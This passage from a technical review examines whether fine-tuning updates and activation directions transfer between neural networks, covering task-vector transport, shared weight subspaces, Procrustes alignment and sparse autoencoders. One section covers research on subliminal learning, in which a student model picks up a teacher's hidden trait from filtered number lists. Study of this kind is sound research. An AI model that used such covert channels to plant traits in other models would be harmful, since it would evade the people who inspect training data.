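2. For each weight, take a majority vote of the examples on whether to raise or lower it in order to reduce the loss.
3. Keep A's entry for that weight if its sign agrees with the vote, and set it to zero otherwise.
4. Multiply what remains by α and add it to B.

Suppose A's update is (3, −2, 1) and B's loss falls at rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2 as the three weights increase. To first order, adding the full update scaled by α changes B's loss by (−0.3 + 1.0 − 0.2)α = +0.5α. Setting the middle entry to zero gives (3, 0, 1), which changes the loss by −0.5α. If the gradient signs are correct and α is small enough, the masked update can't raise the loss. This holds for any vector masked the same way, so it is no evidence that A's direction has the same meaning in B.

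Average accuracy on the five image tasks rose from 54.5% to 64.5% with one labelled image per class and to 68.2% with 50, still far below the 94.7% from direct fine-tuning. For the T5 models, 50 examples per class raised accuracy from 43.5% to 58.5%. These models may not be independently trained, because the target, FLAN-T5, is an instruction-tuned T5 model and could share pretrained weights with the source.

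One variant raises doubts about what A contributes. It keeps the size of every entry in A's update but replaces all the signs with B's votes, and it scored 64.2%, almost the same as the standard method. This variant would produce the same update from τ_A as from −τ_A, the direction that removes the task from the fine-tuned A. The result therefore can't depend on whether fine-tuning raised or lowered a weight in A.

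The sizes of the entries in A's update seem to matter. Replacing the update with random numbers of the same mean and standard deviation, then applying the standard mask, gave an accuracy of only 54.8%. This result doesn't show whether it matters which individual weights changed most in A, or only how much each layer changed. Shuffling the entries within each weight matrix would distinguish these possibilities.

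Another variant combined the magnitudes from A's update with the signs from B's own task vector, which requires fine-tuning B first. It reached 92.9%, close to direct fine-tuning. The paper interprets its results as showing that directions transfer between models while magnitudes do not, but this variant took only the magnitudes from A.

The paper's evidence against magnitudes comes from a third variant, which multiplies each entry of the update by tanh(τ_A·τ_B) when the product τ_A·τ_B is positive and sets it to zero otherwise. With the learning rate and number of steps used, fine-tuning could move a weight by only about 0.02, so the product would be at most about 0.0004. The multiplication probably shrank the update to almost nothing, which would explain why accuracy stayed near its starting value.

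### Mapping the update through activations

Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, try to preserve what the update does to each layer's activations. Their method, THESEUS, works on one layer at a time:

1. Run A and B on the same inputs from the task and record what enters and leaves the layer in each model.
2. Find the rotation or reflection T_in that brings A's inputs to the layer closest to B's, and a second one, T_out, for the outputs.
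3. Convert the layer's update to T_outᵀ·τ_A·T_in, multiply it by α and add it to B.

In a small example, two images enter A's layer as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and B's layer as (0, 1) and (−1, 0). A quarter turn maps A's vectors to B's. If A's update for a single output neuron is (2, 0), the same turn makes it (0, 2). The update then adds 2 to the output for the first image and 0 for the second in both models. Without the turn, it would have added 0 and −2 in B.

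If the layers have different widths, T_in and T_out are rectangular, so a narrow layer's update can fit inside a wider layer. Each layer has its own rotations, and together these need not be a symmetry of either network. THESEUS therefore tests for a looser correspondence than the alignments used for interpolation, which are symmetries.

Rinaldi and colleagues moved fine-tuning updates from a ViT-B/16 to a wider version pretrained on different data. The wider model's average accuracy over eight image tasks rose from 58.8% to 64.6% using one batch of 32 images, and to 69.5% using 50 batches. Direct fine-tuning gave 90.4%. Fitting the rotations requires no labels, but they used labelled validation data to choose α.

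They also moved updates from a 12-layer model to a 24-layer one. To match the depths, they inserted an extra layer after each of A's layers, usually by averaging its weights with the next layer's. This reduced accuracy to 8.5% in the version of A from before fine-tuning and 17.9% in the fine-tuned version. The update computed from these damaged models still raised B's accuracy from 73.6% to 80.2%. An update can evidently help B even when it no longer works in the network it came from, so the gain doesn't show that the update transferred A's whole method of solving the task.

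### Mapping inputs and gradients

Son and colleagues' method, published in May 2026, starts from how an update forms. In plain gradient descent, each step changes a layer's weights by −η·gᵀx, where x is the layer's input, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output, and η is the learning rate. The task vector is the sum of these products. If x in A corresponds to x·R_in in B, and g corresponds to g·R_out, then each product becomes

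−η·(g·R_out)ᵀ(x·R_in) = R_outᵀ·(−η·gᵀx)·R_in,

and the whole update becomes R_outᵀ·τ_A·R_in. The formula is only approximate in these experiments, because their optimiser, AdamW, rescales each entry of the gradient separately.

Bilinear coordinate alignment uses a rule of the same form as THESEUS, but fits the output rotation to gradients instead of activations, so it needs labelled examples. It runs each example forwards and backwards through both pretrained models, fits the two rotations for each layer, and adds the converted update at full size.

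In real models, gradients and activations give different output rotations, though they would give the same one if B were an exact rotated copy of A. Gradients emphasise the output directions that affect the task. With 100 images, converting only the input side gave 61.2% accuracy, slightly below B's zero-shot 62.2%. THESEUS gave 69.0%, and the full bilinear method gave 79.7%.

The method also worked better than THESEUS between models of different sizes. When Son and colleagues used 100 labelled images to move updates to the wider vision transformer, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 76.5%, compared with 61.5% for THESEUS and 92.9% for direct fine-tuning. For the move from 12 to 24 layers, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 83.2%. The 73.0% figure is the average of the eight published zero-shot scores, although the paper gives that average as 70.3%.

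### The methods on one pair of models

The papers' figures are hard to compare because the tasks, scales and amounts of data differ. Son and colleagues ran all the recent methods on the same pair of ViT-B/16 models and the same eight tasks. They also included TransFusion, an earlier method that aligns transformers by permutation. The table shows B's average accuracy.

| Method | What it uses from B | One image per class | Five images per class |
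|---|---|---|---|
| No update | – | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| Unaligned addition | nothing | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| TransFusion | weights | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| Gradient-sign masking | gradients with labels | 70.2% | 70.8% |
| THESEUS | activations | 67.6% | 68.9% |
| Bilinear coordinate alignment | activations, and gradients with labels | 75.5% | 80.0% |
| Direct fine-tuning | full training set | 92.9% | 92.9% |

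With five images per class, bilinear alignment closed 58% of the gap between the zero-shot and fine-tuned scores, gradient-sign masking 28% and THESEUS 22%. Permutation alone closed about 5%, so reordering neurons captures little of any correspondence between these models. The comparison may understate how well THESEUS works, since Rinaldi and colleagues report 71.4% for it with one image per class on the same kind of pair, after choosing the best scale for each task.

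The definition of aligned transfer used so far requires a rewriting rule that is fixed without using the direction's effect. THESEUS comes closest to meeting it, because it fits its rotations to unlabelled inputs without using the update. Bilinear alignment also fits its rotations without using the update, but it uses B's labelled gradients, which can bring in information about the task. Gradient-sign masking does not meet the definition, because it keeps or deletes each entry of the update according to that entry's expected effect on B's loss.

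### Controls for a transport claim

An improvement in B could come from A's update or from the calibration examples used to fit the method. The derivation of bilinear alignment implies that if A's task vector were a single gradient step on those examples and the rotations fitted perfectly, the converted update would equal B's own gradient step on them. A would then have contributed nothing. Real task vectors accumulate 2,000 steps and can contain much more, but experimenters need controls to measure how much.

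| Control | What a gain similar to the real update's would suggest | Results in these papers |
|---|---|---|
| Random update, same procedure | The procedure improves B by itself | Gains of less than 1 point for gradient-sign masking and 0.4 for THESEUS |
| A's update with its entries shuffled | Only the amount of change in each layer matters | None in the main experiments |
| A's update for a different task | The benefit is not specific to the task | None in the main experiments |
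| B trained on the same labelled examples | A's update is unnecessary | Comparisons with a single training step |

The random-update tests are useful but easy to pass. In Rinaldi and colleagues' width experiment, random updates moved through the fitted rotations raised accuracy by 0.2 to 0.4 points, while real updates raised it by 5.8 to 7.9. B's improvement therefore doesn't come from the rotations alone. But a random vector differs from a real update in almost every way, including how its changes are distributed across layers and how strongly they affect typical activations.

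An update for the wrong task can serve as a control, because it would share much of the correct update's general structure. One could take A's update for traffic signs, convert it using satellite images, add it to B and test B on satellite images. If accuracy rose almost as much as with the satellite update, most of the benefit would come from something the tasks share, such as greater sensitivity to fine detail. A second control would use the correct update but fit the rotations on images from an unrelated task. If the update still raised B's accuracy, that would suggest the correspondence between A and B doesn't depend on the task's own data.

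Son and colleagues came close to this when they tested different calibration sets. In the transfer to the wider model, they fitted the rotations using 100 images from only one class of each task. Average accuracy still rose from 57.7% to 66.0%, compared with 76.5% when the 100 images were a random sample. Images of a single class give little information about how to tell the other classes apart, so much of B's gain probably came from A's update. The gap between 66.0% and 76.5% shows that B's data also matter a good deal.

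The comparisons with training B directly are weak because they use only one training step. Son and colleagues gave the wider B one step on the same labelled images. With five images per class, this produced 67.2%, compared with 78.5% for bilinear alignment and 61.7% for THESEUS. One step takes as much computing time as bilinear alignment, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but one step is far from the best use of the data. Five images per class is 50 images for a ten-class task and nearly 2,000 for the largest task, enough for many training steps. The baseline for gradient-sign masking was also a single step, and for the larger vision transformer with 50 images per class, that step did slightly better than the mask, 75.3% against 74.3%.

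### Shared features or a shared output format

An update that passes these controls could still improve B in more than one way. It might strengthen features that both models use, such as the shape of a digit. It might instead mainly change the form of B's output, for example by moving its image vectors closer to the vectors for the ten digit names, without changing how B recognises digits.

The language results for gradient-sign masking don't show which of these explanations is correct. Before the update, the target model scored about 34% on the tasks with three possible answers and about 50% on those with two, which is roughly chance. A model that scores at chance may process the sentences correctly but fail to answer in the required format, so learning the format alone could raise its score considerably.

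Rinaldi and colleagues' test on other T5 models is more informative. They moved updates from T5-3B to the smaller T5-Large, froze the updated model, and trained a new linear classifier on its activations. They also trained a separate classifier on the activations of a frozen T5-Large without the updates. Because the classifiers were separate, a shared output format can't explain a difference between the two versions. With 20 batches of labelled examples, average accuracy was 57.9% without the updates and 79.9% with them. With 100 batches, it was 81.9% without them and 85.8% with them.

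The update evidently changed what a linear classifier could extract from B's activations. This fits shared features better than a shared output format, at least for these tasks. The benefit shrank as the classifier got more data, which suggests that much of the information was already in B and that the update made it easier to extract. All five tasks involve judging how two pieces of text relate, so an update for one might have helped with the others too.

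The image results vary greatly between tasks. The table shows Son and colleagues' scores for bilinear alignment with five images per class.

| Task | B before | B with A's update | B fine-tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 65.8% | 92.2% | 99.7% |
| Traffic signs | 48.4% | 82.0% | 99.0% |
| Satellite images | 50.2% | 78.3% | 94.7% |
| Aerial scenes | 68.2% | 85.7% | 96.8% |
| House numbers | 50.1% | 72.7% | 97.9% |
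| Textures | 56.0% | 68.5% | 83.5% |
| Everyday scenes | 70.4% | 73.1% | 79.4% |
| Car models | 88.6% | 87.7% | 92.1% |

The update closed 78% of the gap for handwritten digits but only 30% for 397 classes of everyday scenes. It slightly lowered accuracy on the 196 car models. Broad distinctions may transfer better than fine ones. Small gains on cars would also be hard to detect, because B was already within four points of its fine-tuned score. The remaining gaps could come from features that B lacks, rotations that fit poorly, or approximations in the method, and accuracy alone isn't enough to determine which.

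Accuracy also can't show that A and B use the same features after the transfer. A rotation fitted to images where wheels and headlights always appear together could map A's wheel feature to B's headlight feature, just as activation matching could pair a wheel neuron with a headlight neuron. To detect this, experimenters would have to test both updated models on images that contain only one of the two.

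## Directions shared by models with a common starting point

Models that start from the same weights share coordinates and usually features, so a direction can have the same effect in both without conversion. When models are pretrained separately, an update from one helps another only after conversion. Agreement between models with a common start is therefore poor evidence that independently trained networks would agree, though it does show how much agreement a common start can produce by itself. Such models are common, since large collections of public models often descend from a single pretrained one.

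### A preference learned from lists of numbers

In 2025 Cloud and co-workers described what they called subliminal learning. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out anything related to owls, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the lists. The student came to prefer owls too. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, add that code and written-out reasoning can also carry traits, and that the effect occurs mainly when teacher and student start from the same weights.

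Blank and colleagues looked for the reason using two unrelated models, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. For each of ten traits, they extracted a steering vector from each model, which shifts the model's behaviour when added to its activations. They then measured whether steering a model with its own vector helped it predict text written under the influence of the same trait. Steering helped when the model had written the text itself, but OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's number lists. With two versions of OLMo-3-7B, steering either version helped it predict text written by either one. The traces a trait leaves in a list of numbers therefore seem to be largely specific to one family of models.

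### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and co-workers explained the effect with an argument about a single training step. Suppose teacher and student both start at weights θ, and let J be the Jacobian there on the inputs used to train the student. The teacher acquires its trait through a small step e·t, where t is the direction that reduces the trait's loss fastest. Its outputs on the student's inputs change by about e·J t. If the student trains to match these outputs under squared error, its first step is proportional to Jᵀ(J t). The dot product of this step with t is proportional to

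tᵀJᵀJ t = ‖J t‖²,

which is never negative. To first order, the student's step therefore can't raise the trait's loss, and it lowers it unless J t is zero. This holds for any inputs, including ones unrelated to the trait.

A student with different starting weights has a different Jacobian, K. Its first step is proportional to Kᵀd, where d is the full difference between the teacher's outputs and the student's. This step's dot product with t is proportional to (K t)·d, which can be positive or negative.

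A network with one hidden neuron shows how this happens. The neuron computes a·x, the main output is u·a·x, and a spare output is v·a·x. The teacher and student both start with a = u = v = 1. Suppose the teacher is trained to increase its main output, which raises a and u to 1.1. Its spare output also rises, to 1.1x, because it depends on a. The student then trains only to match the teacher's spare output. With small gradient steps, its a and v rise together to about 1.05, so its main output also rises to about 1.05x.

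If the student instead starts at a = v = 1 but u = −1, matching the spare output raises a by the same amount as before, but the main output changes from −x to −1.05x. The same step has opposite effects on the main output from the two starting points, as in the a·b·x network.

### Small overlaps over many steps

Cloud and co-workers also demonstrated the effect in a classifier of handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated this experiment with 100 seeds. Each network had two hidden layers of 256 neurons, ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits with the ten digit outputs. The student started from the teacher's initial weights and learned to match only the three spare outputs, on images of random noise. The student never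 trained on a digit or a label, but it classified an average of 55.3% of test digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

The argument above covers only the first step, when the student still has the shared weights. Kitkana and Arora therefore measured the cosine similarity throughout training between the gradient the student followed and the one that would have improved its digit classification. It was positive on 78% of steps but averaged only 0.0075.

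That is small, but the network has about 270,000 weights, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.002, positive or negative. A small overlap that usually has the same sign adds up over the roughly 300 steps of training, while random overlaps mostly cancel.

Kitkana and Arora tested whether the overlap caused the learning by removing it. They subtracted the component along the digit gradient from the student's gradient whenever the two gradients had a positive dot product. Accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. This is good evidence that the overlap matters, but the intervention does slightly more than remove it. It leaves negative overlaps in place, so on balance the remaining steps push against learning digits, and the digit loss rose. Removing overlaps of both signs would be a cleaner test.

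### Disagreement over steering vectors

In many of the language-model experiments, the teacher gets its trait from a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. Its weights are identical to the student's starting weights, so there is no step t and the first-order argument does not apply. Blank and colleagues propose that the prompt acts much like a steering vector added to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns to add a similar vector. If so, the teacher behaves as if it had taken a step in weight space, because adding a fixed vector to a layer's output is equivalent to changing the layer's bias.

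The teacher's vector is the average change the prompt made to its activations, and the student's vector is the average change fine-tuning made to its own. The two vectors became closely aligned during training, but their cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1 when the student was trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. Removing the teacher's vector from its activations while it wrote its lists prevented nearly all of the transfer. In Qwen, reversing the student's shift along its own vector removed more than half of the behaviour. Across 16 animals, the preferences that transferred were mostly those whose vectors could change the original model's stated preference.

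In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) reach a different conclusion about prompted teachers. They trained Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B students on number lists from teachers given either a system prompt or a steering vector. Students of steered teachers imitated the vector, most strongly at the layer where the teacher had received it. Students of prompted teachers showed no such pattern, although their preferences changed at least as much. They also trained a single steering vector, instead of an adapter, on the lists. This worked very well on lists from steered teachers but failed on lists from prompted ones.

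Part of the disagreement may come from how the teams built their vectors. Blank and colleagues derived theirs from the prompt that gave the teacher its trait. Hadley and Gultepe used prompts such as "Tell me about cats", which might shift the activations in a different direction from an instruction to love cats. But that difference can't explain why a vector trained directly on the prompted teachers' lists failed. The teams also used different adapter settings and mostly different models, so the best test would be to run both sets of experiments on the same students.

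Studies also disagree about when transfer occurs. In the small networks, Cloud and co-workers found it with various optimisers and even after a single step of plain gradient descent. In three language models, Blank and colleagues found it only with low-rank fine-tuning and an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales the update to each weight. They think that under plain gradient descent, a few adapter weights with very large gradients obscure the signal. They mention that another team obtained transfer with plain gradient descent after tuning the settings, but Blank and colleagues couldn't reproduce that result. The first-order argument guarantees the sign of the overlap but not its size, so it is compatible with either finding.

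The two teams agree that transfer depends on accidental properties of the shared weights. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. The noise was not learned from data, so two models can evidently share a useful direction that has no counterpart in other models. The team did not give teacher and student different noise, which would have tested more directly whether the noise has to be shared.

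### Two fine-tuning seeds from one base model

Two updates to the same base model are not necessarily similar. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on a larger model's solutions to mathematics problems. They used rank-32 low-rank adapters in the attention layers and repeated the training with two seeds at three learning rates.

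As in Yunis's comparison of weight matrices, each update can be split into parts that each detect one input direction and write to one output direction. The table compares the directions of the strongest part of each update between the two seeds.

| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Cosine between the complete updates | 0.07 at the lowest learning rate, 0.36 at the highest |
| Agreement of the strongest output directions | 0.99 |
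| Agreement of the strongest input directions | 0.07, rising with the learning rate |
| Extra loss halfway between the two | 0.004 |

Training runs with different seeds seem to have produced almost unrelated updates when compared by cosine similarity alone, but there was no loss barrier between the resulting models. Changing the training objective while keeping the seed affected the weights much less than changing the seed did. Training on all the solutions and training only on the correct ones gave updates with a cosine similarity of 0.996.

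Nikolich and colleagues attribute the difference between seeds to the way low-rank adapters start. In the product B·A that forms an adapter's update, A starts with random entries and B starts at zero. Let x_i be the layer's inputs on the training examples, and let g_i be the gradients of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. While B is zero, A receives no gradient, so only B changes in the first step. With plain gradient descent and learning rate η, the update becomes

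B·A = −η·Σ_i g_i (A x_i)ᵀ A.

The update's output directions come from the g_i, which depend on the base model and the data and are therefore the same for both seeds. Its input directions are combinations of the rows of A, which span only 32 random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, so two seeds will share almost no input directions.

The same formula explains why the updates can still do nearly the same thing. On a new input x, the layer's output changes by

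−η·Σ_i g_i·[(A x_i)·(A x)].

Ordinary fine-tuning would give the same expression with x_i·x in the square brackets. Multiplying vectors by a random matrix roughly preserves their dot products, apart from a common scale. Two different choices of A therefore change the output in roughly the same way, even though the entries of the two updates barely resemble each other.

The derivation is exact only for the first step, after which training also changes A. A higher learning rate should move A further from its random start, which fits the rise in cosine from 0.07 to 0.36. Nikolich and colleagues do not show that A stays nearly fixed at the lower rates. Starting both runs from the same A and changing only the data order would test this explanation.

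Two updates with a low cosine can therefore have the same effect, though perhaps only on some inputs. Suppose a rank-one adapter learns the two-feature problem from zero weights, with A fixed at (1, 0) in one run and at (0, 1) in the other. The updates are then the two solutions compared earlier, which have a cosine of zero. They agree on all the training data but differ on the input (1, 0). Nikolich and colleagues measured the loss on answers to school mathematics problems, which resemble the training task, so the two seeds may still differ on other kinds of input.

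A high cosine can also be misleading, because runs with the same seed start from the same A, which makes their input directions more similar regardless of what they learn. Nikolich and colleagues acknowledge that this explains part of the similarity they found between training objectives.

### The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis

A much broader claim about shared directions appeared in December 2025. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, argue that networks with the same architecture tend to use the same small set of weight directions in each layer, largely regardless of their task, data or initialisation. They analysed more than 1,200 models. In its simplest form, their method has four steps:

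1. Take the weight matrix of one layer from every model and stack all the rows into one large table.
2. Subtract the average row.
3. Use a singular value decomposition to find the directions along which the rows vary most, and keep the first few.
4. Project each model's rows onto these directions, add the average back, and test the reconstructed model.

The reconstructed models often worked well. With 16 directions per layer from about 500 vision transformers, reconstruction lowered accuracy from 94.4% to 94.1% for models included in the analysis, and from 91.3% to 87.8% for models left out of it. For Mistral-7B adapters left out of the analysis, reconstruction using directions from 450 other adapters lowered the average score from 73.7 to 72.3.

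Whether these results bear on independently trained networks depends on where the models started.

| Collection | Starting point |
|---|---|
| 500 Mistral-7B adapters | One base model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 |
| About 500 vision transformers | Listed as fine-tuned models under the name of one pretrained model, though the text describes varied initialisations |
| 50 LLaMA-3-8B models | Described as fine-tuned |
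| 9 ResNet-50 classifiers | Separate random weights |
| 20 StyleGAN2 image generators | Some trained from scratch, a few fine-tuned |
| 20 generators of 3D shapes | Separate random weights |

The three largest collections that the abstract highlights are thus mostly or entirely fine-tuned models, and a common base could produce much of their agreement. Subtracting the average row leaves most of the base model's weight matrix in every model's data. Five hundred slightly modified copies of one matrix will share its main directions even if fine-tuning changed each copy in an unrelated way. A variant of the method instead subtracts the average matrix across models, which removes most of the base before the analysis. But the reconstruction adds it back, so a reconstructed model might work mainly because of the base. Analysing only each model's difference from its base would avoid both problems.

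The Mistral adapters don't contain the base weights, but they may share the same random starting values. Kaushik and colleagues analysed the factors A and B separately and found that most of the variation fell within 16 or fewer directions. The adapters' names indicate that they have rank 16. If all 500 started from the same random A and training changed it little, its 16 rows would produce this pattern in A without any learned structure. A shared A is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because 50 adapters would be enough to reveal it, yet reconstructions based on 50 adapters scored only 55.8. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on the stored factors, and that analysing the product B·A would avoid this.

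### Networks trained from scratch

The nine ResNet-50 classifiers are a better test of independent training because each started from separate random weights. Their training datasets included everyday photographs, medical scans, faces and house numbers. Kaushik and colleagues reconstructed five of the classifiers, each time using only directions derived from the other eight. When they kept enough directions to explain 80% of the variation, average accuracy was 77.9%, compared with 81.0% for the originals. When they kept only enough to explain 60%, it fell to 56.7%.

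But each direction in this experiment describes a single kernel, the small grid of weights between one input channel and one output channel, rather than a layer's whole weight matrix. A 3 × 3 kernel gives a vector of only nine numbers. Most of ResNet-50's convolutions use 1 × 1 kernels, which are single numbers and can't be compressed this way. Each reconstructed network also kept its own coefficients for every kernel, so the result shows that the networks build their kernels from similar spatial patterns. What a neuron detects also depends on how it combines its input channels, which can differ completely between networks.

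The experiment with 3D shape generators tests the hypothesis on whole weight matrices. The reconstruction kept 95% of the variation in 18 of 22 layers. The average distance between generated and true shapes rose from 0.051 to 0.087, with large differences between shapes. This is some evidence that separate runs share structure, though keeping 95% of the variation may take many directions.

Networks that lie exactly in a shared subspace can still rely on different features. In the two-feature problem, every solution is exactly the average solution plus a multiple of the single direction (1, −1). This includes both the network that uses only x1 and the one that uses only x2.

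Kaushik and colleagues also prove that two separately trained networks would have similar subspaces under certain conditions. One is that each layer's main weight directions match the directions in which its inputs vary most. Another is that when two networks share a subspace at one layer, the inputs to the next layer vary in nearly the same way in both. Reordering neurons violates this second condition. If a network is copied and the neurons in the copy's first hidden layer are reordered, the two networks still share the first layer's subspace, but their second layers receive inputs in different orders. The theorem therefore doesn't cover even networks that differ only in the order of their neurons, unless someone aligns them first. Kaushik and colleagues present the theory as conditional support and base their claim of universality on the experiments.

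## Directions in activations compared with directions in weights

Researchers can also compare two networks by running them on the same inputs and comparing their activations, as in activation matching. This avoids many of the problems with comparing weights. An activation direction is a vector with one entry per neuron in a layer, and it is added to the layer's output instead of to the weights.

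In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) trained copies of the image classifier ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from three seeds and recorded the 512 activations that feed each copy's final classifier. For each of the 512 dimensions, they calculated the correlation between two copies across test images. The average was 0.005, so a strong response from neuron 7 in one copy barely predicts the response of neuron 7 in another. After Li and Ni rotated one copy's activations to match the other's, the average rose to 0.902. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 0.003 to 0.813.

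### Fitting a rotation on shared inputs

The method is called orthogonal Procrustes alignment. Let Z_A and Z_B contain the two networks' activations, with one row per input and one column per neuron, after subtracting each column's mean. The aim is to find the rotation or reflection R that minimises

‖Z_A·R − Z_B‖², subject to RᵀR = I.

Expanding the square gives ‖Z_A‖² + ‖Z_B‖² − 2·tr(Rᵀ·Z_Aᵀ·Z_B), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on R, so the best R maximises the trace. A singular value decomposition writes Z_Aᵀ·Z_B as U·S·Vᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal with entries s_i ≥ 0. The trace then equals the sum of s_i·q_i, where the q_i are the diagonal entries of the orthogonal matrix VᵀRᵀU. None of them can exceed 1, and all of them equal 1 when

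R = U·Vᵀ.

A single calculation therefore gives the exact optimum, whereas weight matching requires a search. A direction v in A, written as a row vector, becomes v·R in B.

The fit determines R only along directions in which the activations vary. Suppose two images produce the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in A, and (0, 1) and (0, −1) in B. R must then send (1, 0) to (0, 1), but it can send (0, 1) to either (1, 0) or (−1, 0), because neither image's activation in A has a component along (0, 1). In real data, such choices depend on noise.

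For 512 neurons, a rotation has 130,816 free parameters, enough to overfit a small sample. Li and Ni therefore fitted R on half of the test images and measured agreement on the other half. On CIFAR-100, the agreement stayed between 0.807 and 0.817 when they used anywhere from 25% to 75% of the images for fitting. The distances between pairs of images, which no rotation can change, also correlated at 0.823 between seeds, so the agreement doesn't come from the fitting procedure.

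The rotation is only an approximate symmetry of these networks. The final classifier could undo any rotation of its inputs, but a ReLU makes every activation nonnegative before the classifier receives it, and most rotations would produce negative values, so some coordinates are favoured over others. Li and Ni's results also don't show how much of the improvement reordering the neurons alone could achieve.

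Agreement this close to the output is limited evidence of shared features, because two accurate classifiers must both represent "car" somewhere in their last layer, whatever features they use to recognise cars. Differences between classes could account for much of the 0.902. Measuring agreement only among images of the same class would show how much the networks share beyond the class label.

### Why activations can match when weights do not

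Many different weights can produce the same activations on a given dataset. If a layer's inputs have 512 dimensions but vary in only 50 directions, each neuron's weights can change along the other 462 without affecting any activation, provided the bias absorbs any constant shift. Two networks can also have matching activations at a layer's output even if the inputs to that layer differ between them.

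In the earlier network f = a·(w1·x1 + w2·x2), the sum in brackets, h, is identical in A and B on the training data, although A uses only x1 and B only x2. Since a = 1 in both networks, adding 1 to h raises both outputs by 1 on every input, including (1, 0), where their predictions differ. The activation direction therefore transfers literally, unlike the weight direction that raises a by 1.

Adding a vector to a layer's activations bypasses the computation that produced them, so it tests only the layers after the edit. It is equivalent to changing the layer's bias, so it is a very restricted kind of parameter-space direction. An update t to a weight matrix changes the layer's output by t·x, which depends on the input x. For that update to transfer, the layer's inputs and outputs must have the same coordinates across the networks, and x must vary with the data in the same way.

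Comparing two networks neuron by neuron can hide agreement between their activations. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, trained small networks to store 64 artificial features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Because there were fewer neurons than features, each neuron had to carry a mixture of features, which is called superposition. Networks from different seeds mixed their shared features differently, and almost every neuron's best match scored below 0.5. Even if two networks have exactly the same features, a neuron that carries one feature in the first network has a correlation of only about 0.58 with a neuron in the second that mixes that feature equally with two others.

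Longon and colleagues separated the mixtures with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long learned list. Its encoder computes the strength of each direction, and its decoder stores the directions. Interpretability researchers call each direction, together with its strength on each input, a feature. Replacing neurons with SAE features greatly increased agreement between the networks with 16 or 32 neurons but reduced it between those with eight, perhaps because the eight-neuron networks shared fewer features.

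### One rotation between language models

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, argues that a random rotation accounts for most of the difference between the activations of independently trained transformers. McCann studied nine copies of the 70-million-parameter language model Pythia-70m, trained from different seeds on the same text, and toy transformers that keep track of nested brackets and have about 104,000 weights each.

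McCann trained an SAE on one network's residual stream and applied it to another's. The table shows the results with and without a Procrustes rotation. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and negative if the SAE does worse than always outputting the average activation. The last two columns show how closely each SAE feature's strength in one network correlates with its strength in the other on the same text.

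| Networks | Explained variance, unrotated | Explained variance, rotated | Feature correlation, unrotated | Feature correlation, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy, shared input and output weights | below 0 | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.27 to 0.74 |
| Toy, fully independent | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.97 to 0.99 | – | – |
| Pythia-70m | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

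The toy networks in the first row aren't fully independent. McCann trained one network, copied its input and output weights into four others, and froze them, so all five share input and output coordinates. In the second row, the SAE also recovers without shared weights.

McCann also tested steering vectors. A steering vector for sentiment, for example, is a network's average activation on positive sentences minus its average on negative sentences. McCann built vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers from one Pythia copy, then added them unchanged to the activations of other copies. The vectors changed the other copies' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the original copy's.

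McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, and McCann's post *Features of SAEs are universal* describes it as steering in the opposite direction. But the measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the size of a change in the predictions and can't be negative, so the result shows that the vectors didn't have their intended effect but not that their effects were reversed. A random rotation wouldn't be expected to reverse them either. In 512 dimensions, a vector and its randomly rotated copy have a cosine of about 0.04 in magnitude, positive or negative, so the unrotated vector should be nearly perpendicular to the correct one.

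The obvious next test is to rotate the vectors before adding them. McCann claims in the abstract that the rotation transfers steering vectors, but the paper contains no result for a rotated vector, and the post lists an improvement from rotation as a prediction.

### Problems with the evidence for a random rotation

McCann also trained a separate SAE on each network and compared the SAEs' decoder directions without rotating them. In Pythia, the cosine similarity between each direction and its best match averaged 0.91 to 0.93. McCann concludes that the decoders agree between networks and that the rotation affects only the encoders.

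This is hard to reconcile with a nearly random rotation. An SAE's decoder directions have to add up to the network's activations, so if one network's activations are a rotation of another's, the directions for shared features should be rotated too. Among 4,096 unrelated directions in 512 dimensions, the best match for a given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.16.

A shared initialisation could explain both results. If every SAE started from the same random directions and training moved them only a little, their decoders would match each other regardless of what the networks had learned. If two copies of a direction each move by 0.3 of its length in unrelated ways, their cosine is still 0.92. McCann's paper doesn't say how the SAEs were initialised. It describes training and evaluating the Pythia SAEs on a sample of about 65,000 tokens, which is very small for this purpose.

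Other work shows that this explanation is plausible:

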